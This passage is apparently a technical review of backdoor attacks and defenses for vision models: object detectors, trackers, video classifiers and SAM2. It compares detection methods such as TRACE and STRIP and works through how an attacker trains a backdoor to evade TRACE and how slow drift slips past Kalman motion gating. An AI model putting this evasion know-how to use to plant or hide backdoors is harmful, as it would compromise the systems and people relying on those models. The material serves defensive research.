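| Attack | Checkerboard, before | Checkerboard, after | White patch, before | White patch, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes objects' class | 94.6% | 1.5% | 95.0% | 62.3% |
| Makes objects vanish | 99.9% | 25.4% | 96.1% | 56.4% |
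| Creates false objects | 99.8% | 0.0% | 88.2% | 57.0% |

ODPure kept mAP at 52.0% against the class-changing attack with the checkerboard. ZIP, a purification method for classifiers, reduced the attack about as well but left mAP at 30.6%. A classifier can lose fine detail and still give the right label, but a detector needs sharp edges to place its boxes.

The plain white patch was much harder to remove, since it has no fine pattern to destroy. An attacker could also use one against a tracker, though it would do less damage than a patterned trigger. When Huang and colleagues tried different triggers for BadTrack on SiamRPN++, the success AUC under attack on LaSOT was 28.05 with a white patch, compared with 19.51 for the checkerboard and 9.13 for a colorful pattern. The white patch still lowered the tracker's AUC by about 19 points.

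ODPure takes about 15 seconds per image on one graphics card, so purifying one second of video at 30 frames per second would take seven and a half minutes. That is too slow for live use against BadTrack, whose trigger appears in every frame after the first. FSBA's trigger can work from the first frame alone, so a defender could purify only that frame, which would take about 15 seconds. Nobody appears to have tried this. The defender would need a way to choose among the 45 restored templates, because the user supplies the first box and there are no predicted boxes to group. The diffusion model might also invent details that make the template a worse match for the real object.

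### Why flips and crops are harder to use

Flipping, shifting or cropping an image changes the trigger's appearance or position. A cat's label should stay the same after any of these changes, so the defender can use the classifier's new output directly. Li and colleagues ruled out such changes for trackers because preprocessing must not move the object.

That rule is stricter than necessary, because a defender who knows how the frame changed can convert the box back. If a tracker centers its box 100 pixels from the left edge of a flipped crop that is 255 pixels wide, the center is 155 pixels from the left edge of the original. The defender would also have to flip the template, or the tracker would be comparing a car facing left with one facing right. But flipping does little to a checkerboard trigger, which either looks the same afterward or has its black and white squares swapped.

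Shifts and crops are more troublesome. If a shift moves the target off center, the cosine window lowers its score and a nearby object could outscore it. The defender could move the window along with the target, but only by assuming that the last box was correct. A crop can cut the target out of view.

### Run-time detection on detectors

*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest comparison of input-perturbation methods on models that predict boxes. It introduces a method called TRACE and tests it on 42 backdoored models, covering seven attacks, three datasets and three architectures. Some attacks create false objects, others change classes, and others make objects vanish. One is triggered when two ordinary objects, such as a person and an umbrella, appear together.

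TRACE had four main rivals:

- STRIP, the classifier defense that looks for predictions that stay too certain when the image changes. *Supplementary Material for "Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models"* (2025) describes the adapted version, which blends the whole image with 100 random noise patterns and averages the entropy over all the boxes.
- Detector Cleanse, a similar method designed for detectors. It blends pieces of 100 clean objects into each predicted box and flags the image if the average entropy is unusually low or high.
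- TeCo, which applies 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths and measures how evenly the predictions hold up across them.
- SCALE-UP, which multiplies the pixel values and checks whether the predictions stay the same.

The table shows AUROCs on COCO, averaged over the seven attacks.

| Detector | TRACE | Detector Cleanse | TeCo | STRIP | SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.900 | 0.657 | 0.578 | 0.539 | 0.469 |
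| DETR | 0.824 | 0.635 | 0.569 | 0.533 | 0.471 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.849 | 0.633 | 0.597 | 0.554 | 0.457 |

The three classifier methods were close to chance, and SCALE-UP was slightly below it. Detector Cleanse did a little better, but it uses different criteria for different attacks, so a defender would need to know which attack to expect. Its code was not public, so Zhang and colleagues wrote their own version from the published description.

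### Why the classifier methods fail

STRIP transfers poorly to object detection partly because an image can contain many objects. In one setting, the adapted STRIP flagged an image if its average entropy fell outside the range from 0.3 to 0.7. Suppose an image has twelve boxes, eleven with a normal entropy of 0.5 and one false object with an entropy of zero. The average is 0.46, well inside the normal range. More than 40% of the boxes would need zero entropy to bring the average below 0.3.

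A vanished object causes a different problem, because it leaves no box whose entropy the defender can measure. STRIP's results on COCO fit this explanation. Its AUROC was 0.64 to 0.73 for the attack that creates a false object, which leaves at least one suspiciously stable box to find, but 0.50 to 0.55 for the basic vanishing attack.

Detector Cleanse fits this pattern less well, because it did slightly better against the vanishing attack than against the false-object attack on all three architectures. Its attack-specific criteria may explain this, or the vanishing trigger may also disturb nearby boxes.

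Zhang and colleagues add that these methods change every pixel in the same way, although most of a typical image is background. A clean object can also be very stable. Stop signs have a standard shape and color, and detectors recognize them confidently almost anywhere, so their results on a stability test are much like those of triggers.

TeCo's weak results are more surprising, because ODPure relies on a similar idea. Zeng and colleagues found that attack success varied widely across corruptions, while clean mAP fell more evenly. But those figures are averages over thousands of images, whereas TeCo has to find the same pattern in a single image, where the detector may still find one real object under blur but not noise, and another under noise but not blur.

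### How TRACE works

TRACE runs one test for false objects and another for vanished ones. To test for false objects, it blends the image with pictures of other scenes at an opacity of about 15% and records the detector's confidence in each object for each blend. Detectors use context, so their confidence in a real car changes when traces of a forest or a volcano appear around it. Their confidence in a trigger they have learned to label "person" depends much less on the surroundings. In one example with 50 backgrounds, the variance of that confidence was only 0.008.

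TRACE then takes the lowest variance of any object in the image, so a single suspicious box isn't averaged out. To avoid flagging stop signs and similar objects, it excludes any object that looks too much like a reference picture of its class. The reference pictures come from the internet, one for each of COCO's 80 classes.

The detector reports nothing where an object has vanished, so TRACE looks for vanished objects by pasting small stop signs at random places in the image and checking whether the detector finds them. In a clean image, it nearly always does. A trigger that makes objects vanish also suppresses a sign placed beside it, so the detector's confidence in that sign drops sharply. When the sign covers the trigger completely, confidence recovers, and the hidden object may reappear.

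The final score is

score = σ(V_F) − σ(V_B), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ)

V_B is the lowest variance from the background test, and V_F is the variance from the stop-sign test, which covers both the signs' confidence and any newly appearing objects. TRACE flags an image if its score is above a threshold. A defender with no data for choosing a threshold can set it to zero, which flags any image whose V_F is larger than its V_B. Zhang and colleagues report that this rule still beat Detector Cleanse, even when Detector Cleanse used its best thresholds.

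TRACE did worst when the trigger was a pair of ordinary objects, with AUROCs on COCO between 0.75 and 0.82. Those objects look normal and depend on context in the usual way.

The class-changing attack in these tests may also have been weaker than it looked. *BadDet+* showed in January 2026 that on COCO, object detectors with this kind of backdoor still detected the original class alongside the attacker's for 45% to 76% of triggered objects. BadDet+'s own attack cut that share to about 3% or less, and its triggers work at different sizes and positions. BadDet+ did not test this attack against TRACE or any other run-time backdoor detector, so TRACE's performance against it is unknown.

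### An attacker who knows about TRACE

Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains the backdoor to evade TRACE. The attacker minimizes

L_backdoor + λ · L_evade

L_backdoor is the usual loss for training a backdoored model. L_evade penalizes any difference, in either of TRACE's tests, between an image's variance with the trigger and its variance without it. A larger λ puts more weight on evasion. The table shows TRACE's AUROC, followed by the attack's success rate.

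| λ | Creates a false object | Makes an object vanish | Changes an object's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.942, 97.5% | 0.851, 89.3% | 0.929, 94.7% |
| 0.00005 | 0.879, 94.4% | 0.794, 84.1% | 0.886, 93.3% |
| 0.0001 | 0.747, 84.3% | 0.576, 75.2% | 0.702, 81.0% |
| 0.0005 | 0.620, 73.3% | 0.594, 58.3% | 0.614, 68.1% |

Evading TRACE clearly makes an attack less effective, but with λ at 0.0001, the vanishing attack still works three times out of four, and TRACE does little better than chance at detecting it. An attacker who would accept that success rate can therefore get past TRACE. These results support a weaker conclusion than that of Zhang and colleagues, who say TRACE resists such attacks.

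Whether 75% is enough depends on how the failures are spread over a video. Suppose a tracking-by-detection pipeline drops a track after 30 missed frames in a row. If the attack succeeded independently on each frame, the chance of 30 successes in a row would be 0.75³⁰, or about 0.02%. But neighboring frames look alike, so an attack that works on one will probably work on the next, which makes long runs of missed detections much more likely.

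### The cost on video

TRACE's recommended settings use 30 backgrounds and 50 sets of pasted signs, so each frame needs 80 extra passes through the detector. At 30 frames per second, that comes to 2,400 extra passes for each second of video. If each pass takes 5 milliseconds, a single graphics card would need 12 seconds to check one second of video.

| Method | Altered copies per frame | Passes per second of video |
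|---|---|---|
| TeCo | 75 | 2,250 |
| TRACE | 80 | 2,400 |
| STRIP, as adapted | 100 | 3,000 |
| Detector Cleanse, 12 boxes tested separately | 1,200 | 36,000 |

Zhang and colleagues chose TRACE's settings to balance accuracy and speed, and they list the extra time as a limitation. They report no running time in seconds in the main paper, so the 12-second figure above depends entirely on the assumed detector speed.

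False alarms are just as serious. A false-positive rate of 1% means 18 false alarms a minute. Even if the defender accepts that rate, a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 catches only about 30% of triggered frames, assuming the scores of clean and triggered frames follow normal distributions of equal width. Under the same assumption, Detector Cleanse, with an AUROC of 0.657, catches about 4%.

The defender also has to decide what to do after an alarm. Zeng and colleagues criticize run-time detectors for only being able to discard the suspicious image. A tracker can skip one frame without much harm because the search region will still contain the target. But if the 60 by 80 target moves 5 pixels per frame, skipping 28 consecutive frames is enough to lose it, so a run of false alarms lasting just under a second could cause the same failure as an attack.

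#### Checking fewer frames

Checking one frame per second would cut TRACE's extra passes to 80 a second and its false alarms to 0.6 a minute. At 5 milliseconds a pass, a single card could finish each frame's checks in 0.4 seconds, leaving time for the detector's normal work.

Testing only sampled frames can miss short triggers. A trigger visible for ten frames has a one-in-three chance of appearing in a sampled frame, and the test may miss it even then. An attacker who knows the schedule could avoid the sampled frames, so the defender should choose them at random. With a tracker, the defender should also check every frame used as a template, because a trigger there can affect the whole video.

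#### Pooling scores over time

Averaging the scores from several frames can make a weak test much stronger, but only if the frames differ enough. With the same bell curves, an AUROC of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 1%, suppose the defender averages ten frames:

| Frames averaged | Correlation between scores | Triggered clips caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 30% |
| 10 neighboring frames | 0.9 | 34% |
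| 10 frames spread further apart | 0.3 | 74% |
| 10 independent frames | 0 | over 99% |

The correlations are assumptions, since nobody appears to have measured them for TRACE. Under these assumptions, the defender gains little by averaging neighboring frames. Frames taken a second apart would be more useful, but the trigger would have to stay in view for all ten seconds, and the alarm might come long after the tracker lost its target. Checking whether the boxes themselves move plausibly is a different method from pooling TRACE's scores, and it needs no altered copies.

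### Using these methods on trackers

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have run TRACE, Detector Cleanse, TeCo or SCALE-UP on a single-object tracker. Li et al. and Huang et al. tested only alterations meant to disable the trigger. Work on STRIP has come closer to such a test. Cheng built one version of TAT to evade STRIP, and a later study tried STRIP on SAM2, which segments objects in video.

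TRACE could check the detector in a tracking-by-detection pipeline without changes, but a class-agnostic tracker would need a different version. The background test relies on the detector using context to recognize classes. On a tracker, it would have the same problem as STRIP, because the output for a clean target should stay stable too.

The pasted-object test seems easier to adapt. A tracker has no class for stop signs, but it should respond to copies of its own target. The defender could paste small pieces of the template at different places in the search region and record the scores there before the cosine window adjusts them. If BadTrack's patch is in view, copies beside it should score unusually low, and a copy that covers it should score normally. This would not catch FSBA when the trigger is only in the first frame, because the template and every copy would contain the trigger.

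Each altered search region would still need its own pass, so 50 of them per frame would mean 1,500 extra passes a second. Tracker inputs are fairly small, at 255 by 255 pixels for SiamRPN++, compared with 640 by 640 for the YOLOv5 detectors in the TRACE tests. The tracker can also compute the template's features once and reuse them. Each pass would therefore take less computation, but the defender would probably still have to limit the checks to some of the frames.

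## Tests on video classifiers and video segmentation models

Trackers differ from image classifiers in two ways, either of which could make a defense fail. They take video as input, and their output is structured, meaning it marks places in the frame instead of giving one label. Tests on trackers can't separate the effects of these differences, but some other models have only one of them. A video classifier takes in a clip and returns a single label, such as "archery". An image segmentation model takes in one picture and labels every pixel, so it has structured output but no time dimension.

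### Video classifiers

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Video Based Action Recognition*, tested image defenses on SlowFast, a network that recognizes human actions in video clips. They trained it on 32-frame clips from UCF-101, a dataset with 101 action classes, and gave it backdoors with six triggers. They took five from image attacks and added them to each frame separately. The sixth, their own, slightly changes the frequencies of the whole clip, so each frame gets a different faint pattern and no single frame contains the trigger.

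They scanned the models with Neural Cleanse and two related methods, PT-RED and TABOR, which also reconstruct a trigger for each class. The table shows the anomaly index of the attacker's target class, where a value above 2 counts as a detection. The last column shows the share of triggered clips that STRIP caught at a false-alarm rate of 15%.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | PT-RED | TABOR | STRIP |
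|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square (BadNets) | 134.1 | 13.5 | 7.2 | 93.5% |
| Faint picture (Blended) | 173.1 | 9.6 | 18.7 | 96.8% |
| Wave pattern (SIG) | 269.2 | 2.3 | 15.5 | 98.8% |
| Slight warp (WaNet) | 166.7 | 23.5 | 120.6 | 24.5% |
| Frequency change in each frame (FTtrojan) | 3.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 24.9% |
| Frequency change across the clip | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 25.7% |

Neural Cleanse caught all five triggers added frame by frame and missed the one spread across the clip. A time dimension therefore doesn't stop trigger inversion unless the trigger uses it. STRIP, by contrast, did no better on WaNet and FTtrojan than on the spread trigger, although neither depends on time. Li, Wang and colleagues attribute STRIP's misses to how hard these triggers are to see.

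Some of the detections are weaker than they look. The anomaly index described in the paper omits the usual factor of 1.4826, which makes every value about 48% larger. With that factor, PT-RED's indices for SIG and FTtrojan would be about 1.6 and 1.8, both below the threshold of 2. Neural Cleanse's indices above 100 would still be far above it. If clean classes followed a normal distribution, about 18% of them would exceed 2 without the factor, compared with about 5% with it. The scans also covered only 10 of the 101 classes to save computation, and the paper gives no results for a clean model.

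The repair results are the share of triggered clips that still received the attacker's label after repair. NAD fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean data, then trains the original to match the copy's internal attention. The last column gives the results for fine-tuning with a recovered trigger.

| Trigger | No defense | Pruning | NAD | Recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.6% | 61.7% | 98.3% | 49.3% |
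| Blended | 99.4% | 92.9% | 99.9% | 84.9% |
| SIG | 99.9% | 96.8% | 99.9% | 22.9% |
| WaNet | 95.3% | 89.7% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| FTtrojan | 83.4% | 8.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Spread across the clip | 97.9% | 86.8% | 86.1% | 97.9% |

FTtrojan is the best comparison for the spread trigger because both work by changing frequencies. FTtrojan's changes are even fainter, yet all three repairs nearly removed it, so faintness alone can't explain why the spread trigger survived. But FTtrojan was also the weakest attack before repair, which may have made it easier to remove. In the last column, the model with the spread trigger has exactly the same attack success and clean accuracy as before the repair. The defense may have left the model unchanged because the scan found nothing.

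#### Clip sampling and changing triggers

Video classifiers usually sample short clips from a longer video and crop the frames. Hammoud, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Look, Listen, and Attack* that this can remove a trigger by accident, since the sampling may skip a triggered frame and the crop may cut off the corner that holds the trigger. An attacker can prepare for this during training. In the paper's tests, the attack was most reliable across different numbers of triggered test frames when each poisoned training clip had the trigger in just one frame. Li, Wang and colleagues also tested the spread trigger against sampling. They added it to 32 frames and kept only 16, and it still worked on 96.4% of clips with another video classifier, S3D.

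Hammoud and colleagues compared static triggers, which are the same on every frame, with changing ones, such as a patch that moves. Both worked well on I3D, a third video classifier. On UCF-101, the patch succeeded 99.6% of the time when static and almost 100% when it moved. The gain was larger for the Blended attack on HMDB51, a smaller set of action clips, where success rose from 86.7% with a static trigger to 96.0% with a changing one.

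Triggers that change between frames could make trigger inversion require much more computation. A trigger for one 224 by 224 color frame has 150,528 values, while one that can differ across 32 frames has about 4.8 million. Hammoud and colleagues considered that search too computationally demanding to run. A defender could search for one pattern and copy it to every frame, keeping the number of values at 150,528, but this would only suit static triggers.

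They did test STRIP and pruning. STRIP detected the patch and the FTtrojan trigger, but not triggers that look like ordinary video faults, such as lag or motion blur. The FTtrojan result conflicts with the 24.9% in the table above, possibly because their FTtrojan backdoor worked 99.3% of the time, compared with 83.4% in the SlowFast test. A weaker backdoor should give less stable predictions when STRIP blends clips. Pruning reduced clean accuracy to chance while attack success stayed very high, even for the image triggers. Pruning can therefore fail on a model that outputs only one label.

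### Image segmentation models

*Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation*, a 2023 paper on the IBA attack, said it was unclear how to extend existing defenses to segmentation. In *Poisoning the Pixels*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) have since adapted six defenses and tested them on street scenes against three older attacks and six versions of their own attack, BadSeg. BadSeg poisons training images and changes the labels of selected pixels. The table shows the share of targeted pixels assigned the attacker's class, along with STRIP's AUROC.

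| Attack | No defense | Fine-tuning on 10% clean data | Pruning 10% of channels | STRIP AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFBA, patch on the object | 78.6% | 31.2% | 77.9% | 0.48 |
| IBA, patch near the object | 83.1% | 38.7% | 82.0% | 0.46 |
| BadSeg, car becomes person | 93.5% | 49.0% | 93.4% | 0.43 |
| BadSeg, car becomes road | 94.3% | 52.9% | 93.4% | 0.50 |
| BadSeg, road becomes car | 98.4% | 58.1% | 98.0% | 0.52 |

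Fine-tuning cut each attack's success by around half, but with 1% clean data it had almost no effect. Pruning barely affected any of the attacks. STRIP performed near chance even on the older attacks, which use visible patches.

Zhang, Tian and colleagues applied STRIP by measuring the entropy at each pixel and combining the values into one score per image. As with a detector's boxes, this could hide the effect on a small object. But the attack that turns road into car affects a much larger area, and STRIP's AUROC was still only 0.52, so averaging doesn't seem to fully explain STRIP's poor result.

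*ConSeg* (2025) uses an ordinary object, such as a motorbike, cut from another image as its trigger. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, STRIP missed more than 98% of triggered images on each of three datasets, and the attack still worked over 80% of the time after fine-tuning on 20% of the clean data. In the same tests, entropy clearly separated images with IBA's trigger from clean ones, but Zhang, Tian and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.46 for that attack. The two groups used different segmentation models, and STRIP has no standard form for segmentation, so either difference could explain the conflict.

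### Time or structured output

Structured output looks like the bigger obstacle for STRIP. STRIP caught 93.5% of video clips with a white square on every frame, but it was near chance on segmentation models with patch triggers. It was also near chance on object detectors, which have structured output too and can work on single images. The IBA result in *ConSeg* is the main evidence against this explanation.

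The trigger-inversion defense Neural Cleanse failed on video classifiers when the attacker spread the trigger over time, but its adapted versions also did poorly on detectors that process single images. Pruning worked against some video-classifier backdoors and failed against others.

These comparisons mix different networks, triggers and versions of the defenses. A better experiment would give one backbone two heads, one for labels and one for masks, and plant the same trigger in both. Running each head on single images and on clips would separate the effect of time from the effect of output type. No such test appears to have been published as of December 2026.

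### BadVSFM on SAM2

SAM2, a video segmentation model from Meta, has both features. The user marks an object with a point, a box or a full mask, and SAM2 returns a mask of that object in every frame, using a memory of earlier frames. It is class-agnostic, so it is closer to a single-object tracker than the other models here.

BadVSFM, an attack published in December 2025 and later revised, makes the object's mask disappear. Its developers tested it on SAM2 and four related models: MedSAM2, BioSAM2, SAM2-Long and EdgeTAM. They first tried four ordinary image attacks on SAM2, poisoning 5% of the training data. On DAVIS, a standard set of 150 videos, none of these attacks emptied the mask in more than 4.0% of frames. The attacks had hardly worked, since a clean SAM2 already returned an empty mask in 2.1% of frames when given a point. They never succeeded when SAM2 was given a box or a full mask.

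In BadVSFM, the attacker controls training, which has two stages. The first trains the image encoder, which turns frames into features, to give triggered frames distinctive features. The second trains the mask decoder to turn those features into the attacker's chosen mask. Extra losses in both stages keep behavior on clean inputs close to that of a reference model.

With the Blended trigger, this raised attack success on DAVIS to 95.3% for points, 94.1% for boxes and 66.1% for masks. A full mask gives the model much more information about the object, which makes the object harder to erase, but on BioSAM2 the attack still succeeded 88.6% of the time with a full mask.

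The developers tested five defenses on SAM2 with a patch trigger: fine-tuning, pruning, STRIP, Spectral Signatures and PGBD. PGBD, from 2025, uses prototypes (typical feature vectors) to guide a repair of the model's internal activations. The first three number columns show attack success for each kind of prompt, and the last shows mean IoU on clean videos with a point prompt.

| Defense | Point | Box | Mask | Clean IoU, point |
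|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 92.2% | 48.3% | 0.556 |
| Fine-tuning, 1% clean data | 97.4% | 90.8% | 49.3% | 0.655 |
| Fine-tuning, 10% clean data | 97.8% | 98.4% | 44.1% | 0.784 |
| Pruning, 5 channels | 91.5% | 92.3% | 46.7% | 0.544 |
| Pruning, 30 channels | 98.2% | 96.6% | 42.4% | 0.538 |
| Spectral Signatures | 97.9% | 88.8% | 53.2% | 0.820 |
| PGBD | 91.5% | 91.9% | 45.3% | 0.544 |
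| STRIP | 97.9% | 92.2% | 53.0% | 0.834 |

No defense lowered attack success by more than six points, and several raised it. Unlike many classifiers, the model had plenty of room to improve during fine-tuning, and its mean IoU with a point prompt rose from 0.556 to 0.784. The backdoor still became slightly stronger, which favors the other explanation for weak repairs, that clean data doesn't train the model to change its response to the trigger.

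The STRIP row is harder to interpret because clean IoU rose to 0.834, even though STRIP normally checks inputs without changing the model. The developers may have used it to filter the training data and then retrained SAM2. They give no detection rate or AUROC, so the table doesn't show how well STRIP separates triggered frames from clean ones. PGBD's point-prompt scores are identical to those for pruning five channels, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

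Altering the video did not disable the trigger either. In a separate test with a point prompt, attack success fell from 91.8% to 73.8% when the trigger was motion-blurred and to 68.1% when three quarters of it was covered. With a full mask as the prompt, heavy JPEG compression raised attack success from 42.7% to 76.1%, so a defender who compressed frames to damage the trigger could make the attack more effective.

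All these tests used videos with the trigger in every frame, so they can't show whether a brief trigger would stay active through SAM2's memory.

### Why ordinary attacks failed on SAM2

BadVSFM's developers looked for the cause in the encoder's gradients, which give the direction in which training would change its weights. They took pairs of clean and triggered frames and computed

cos(g₁, g₂) = (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

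where g₁ is the gradient for the clean frame and g₂ the gradient for the triggered one. A value near 1 means that both frames push the weights in the same direction, and a negative value means that they push in opposing directions.

With the ordinary patch attack, the average was about 0.27, and fewer than 5% of pairs were negative. With BadVSFM, the average was −0.214, and 95.2% of pairs were negative. The developers conclude that ordinary poisoning trains the encoder to process clean and triggered frames similarly, so it never forms a separate response to the trigger. Maps of the encoder's attention fit this account. After the ordinary attack, attention stayed on the object and background with or without the patch, but after BadVSFM it peaked at the patch.

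These measurements could be a symptom of the failure as well as its cause, since any model that ignores a trigger will treat both frames alike. Removing one training stage at a time gives stronger evidence, and shows that BadVSFM works because of its encoder stage. Without that stage, attack success with point prompts fell to 3.9%, about the same as for an ordinary attack. Without the decoder stage, success was 94.4%, although clean performance was much worse.

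Not every attack on this kind of model needs such a stage. Zhang, Tian and colleagues attacked a Segment Anything model, from the same family as SAM2, by optimizing the trigger and changing the masks in the training data. Their attack erased masks 90.8% of the time. They tested it on images of laboratory materials, so it may not carry over to video. Still, better triggers might have made the ordinary attacks on SAM2 work. The SAM2 comparison covers only one poisoning rate and five passes through the data.

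### Do successful attacks hide in internal features?

BadVSFM, like FSBA, was developed after attacks designed for images had failed. Li and colleagues built FSBA after a label-flipping image attack failed on SiamFC++. Image attacks thus transfer poorly too, at least to these models. The attacks that succeed change internal features, while a defense like STRIP looks only at outputs.

The defense results don't fit this reading very well. Of the five defenses tried on BadVSFM, only STRIP relies on outputs alone. Pruning, Spectral Signatures and PGBD all use internal activations, and they also failed.

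*Poisoning the Pixels* also tests whether a backdoor must hide in the victim's internal features to evade defenses, because BadSeg only poisons data and has no loss that acts on those features. If hiding there were necessary, the defenses should have done better against BadSeg, but they mostly failed. STRIP and pruning also failed against older attacks that use simple patches as triggers. Zhang, Tian and colleagues also tried Beatrix, which looks for unusual correlations among internal features, and it did poorly too. Its AUROC was at most 0.53, except against an attack that turns sidewalk into road, where it was 0.655. Beatrix's reported AUROCs match its accuracy at a fixed threshold, so a different threshold might have separated the images better.

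Brosch and Maag (2026), in *RePAIR*, found evidence that points the other way. In the segmentation models they studied, the backdoor could change the final prediction much more than the internal features. If a trigger makes a car look like road in the output, features from an earlier layer may still indicate a car. They model the attack as moving an amount of probability ξ from the victim class v to the target class t:

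q = p + ξ(eₜ − eᵥ)

where p holds the pixel's normal class probabilities, q holds those under attack, and eₜ and eᵥ pick out the two classes. The target overtakes the victim once ξ exceeds half the gap between them. If a pixel normally has a probability of 0.8 for car and 0.1 for road, moving just over 0.35 is enough.

Brosch and Maag's defense, released in October 2026, uses this disagreement. It compares the output with the internal evidence at each pixel and, where the two conflict, moves the prediction back toward the victim class. It needs neither labels nor retraining, and they report that it greatly reduces attack success while mostly preserving clean performance. Earlier feature-based defenses may have failed partly because they analyzed whole images instead of checking for local conflicts.

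The same idea could apply to a Siamese tracker, though it has no classes to compare. A defender could check whether the backbone's features still match the template at a position that the classification head scores as background. This might catch a backdoor that acts mainly through the head. It would probably miss FSBA, because FSBA alters the features themselves, which could make both the match and the score wrong.

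## How long the trigger must be visible, and what temporal-consistency checks can catch

A trigger in a single frame can disrupt tracking throughout a video if the tracker takes its template from that frame. In the published tests, a trigger that appears only in later frames has to stay in view to do as much damage. Temporal-consistency checks test whether the boxes in successive frames fit together as plausible motion of one object. Most of them need some normal frames for comparison, and a trigger in the first frame can leave them with none.

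### One frame or every frame

In 2022, Li and colleagues tested FSBA separately with the trigger in only the first frame and in the first 10% of frames. The table shows success AUC. The GOT10K videos average about 100 frames and the LaSOT videos about 2,500.

| Tracker and test set | No trigger | First frame only | First 10% of frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiamFC++, GOT10K | 70.54 | 35.82 | 13.32 |
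| SiamFC++, LaSOT | 49.25 | 16.39 | 5.56 |
| SiamRPN++, GOT10K | 54.20 | 18.32 | 16.63 |
| SiamRPN++, LaSOT | 38.36 | 7.39 | 5.61 |

One triggered frame caused most of the drop in tracking performance in every row, even on LaSOT, where thousands of clean frames usually follow it. A SiamFC++ model without a backdoor lost less than three points under the same conditions.

Li and colleagues explain this by treating tracking as a first-order Markov process, in which each frame's crop depends on the previous frame's result. The more a trigger disturbs one frame, the longer the error should last. Their SiamFC tests fit this explanation. Extending the trigger from one frame to 10% of frames lowered precision on OTB100 by another 12 points for a weak backdoor trained on 4% poisoned data, but by only 3 more points for one trained on 10%.

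The Markov account probably explains only part of the effect, because a trigger in the fixed template does harm even when the box is correctly placed. Both of Li and colleagues' settings put the trigger in the first frame. A test with a clean first frame and the trigger in the next ten would show how much of the damage carries over from one box to the next, but they report no such test for FSBA.

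Huang and colleagues ran a test of that kind in 2023, using BadTrack on OSTrack. They kept the template clean and put the trigger in the first N frames after it, with N between 100 and 1,000. The damage grew with N, but even 1,000 triggered frames did much less harm than triggering every frame. They also tried putting the trigger in one frame out of every M. Even when they triggered every second frame, the attack was much weaker than when they triggered all of them.

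BadTrack seems to do little lasting damage, based on a rough calculation. If each triggered frame spoiled only its own result, triggering half the frames would give OSTrack a success AUC on LaSOT of about 43, halfway between its scores with no frames triggered and with all frames triggered. Huang and colleagues' plotted scores with half the frames triggered are roughly 40 or higher. They conclude that the damage is proportional to the number of triggered frames, regardless of where those frames appear in the video. The exception is when the box has moved so far that the search region no longer contains the target.

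In FSBA's two physical trials, one with a tablet and one with a person, the printed trigger was on the target itself, so it could stay in view as long as that side faced the camera. The backdoored SiamFC++ drew its boxes too small, and by the end of the tablet video it was tracking the wrong object. With only one video per object and no scores, the trials show that a printed trigger can work, but not how often it works or how briefly it can appear. They do suggest that it is easy to keep the trigger continuously exposed, for example as a patch on a jacket.

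### How the checks work

Temporal-consistency checks that use only the bounding boxes take much less compute than perturbing frames, because they need no extra passes through the model. Other temporal-consistency checks compare images as well as boxes, or run the tracker a second time.

#### Motion gating

A motion gate rejects a box that is too far from where the object should be. It usually relies on a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of the object's position p and velocity v. For one coordinate, each new frame involves four steps:

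1. Predict the new position, p⁻ = p + v.
2. Compute the residual r = z − p⁻, where z is the center of the tracker's new box.
3. Reject the box if r is larger than the gate in either direction.
4. Otherwise update the estimates, p = p⁻ + αr and v = v + βr.

A full Kalman filter calculates α and β from the assumed noise in the boxes and the motion. The examples below fix α at 0.5 and β at 0.2. If a tracker's normal errors have a standard deviation of 4 pixels, a gate of three standard deviations extends 12 pixels on each side.

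After rejecting a box, the defender can also protect the next frame by centering its search region on the predicted position instead of the rejected box. For the 60 by 80 target used earlier, the crop extends about 140 pixels from its center. If the estimated velocity is off by 2 pixels per frame, the target's center stays inside the crop for 70 frames, or a little over two seconds at 30 frames per second, so BadTrack's trigger would have to stay visible for longer than that.

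#### Forward-backward tracking

The defender runs the tracker forward for a few frames, takes the last box as a new template, and tracks backward to the start. If the tracker followed the target throughout, the final box should land on the original one. If it jumped to another object, the backward run will probably follow that object and end in the wrong place. The check roughly doubles the computation.

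A forward-backward check uses the same tracker for both runs, which could be a weakness. If a backdoor sets the box's distance from the target according to how the trigger looks in each frame, the backward run would repeat the same errors in reverse and could end exactly where the forward run started. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a forward-backward test on a backdoored tracker.

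#### Comparing appearance with earlier frames

A defender can save crops from earlier boxes, compute their features with a neural network, and measure how similar the current crop's features are. If the box has slid from a cyclist onto the road, the current crop should no longer resemble the earlier ones. The suspect tracker's own backbone is a poor choice for computing the features because FSBA alters them. The comparison is also weak when the box lands on a similar object, as it often does under BadTrack.

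To check a video frame for tampering, *AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) estimates optical flow, the movement of each part of the picture between frames, and uses it to shift earlier frames into line with the current one. It then runs the model on the shifted frames and the current frame. A large difference between the outputs suggests that someone has tampered with the current frame.

#### Comparing class and motion

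*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller et al., 2023) introduces PercepGuard, which checks whether an object moves like the class the detector assigned it. A recurrent neural network predicts the class from only the positions and sizes of the object's bounding boxes. People have tall, narrow boxes, for instance, and cars usually cross the frame faster. If the prediction differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm. A class-agnostic tracker gives no label, so the operator would have to supply one.

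### How slow drift gets through

Suppose a backdoored tracker's box suddenly jumps 100 pixels. The residual is about 100, and a 12-pixel gate rejects the box at once.

Now suppose the trigger adds 3 pixels of sideways drift per frame. The first residual is 3 pixels, so the box passes the gate and the filter raises its velocity estimate. The residual peaks at 3.9 pixels in the second frame and drops below 1 by the sixth, because the filter now models the drift as the object's motion. After 47 frames (about 1.6 seconds), the gate has accepted every box, but the latest box is 141 pixels from the target, whose center has left the search region.

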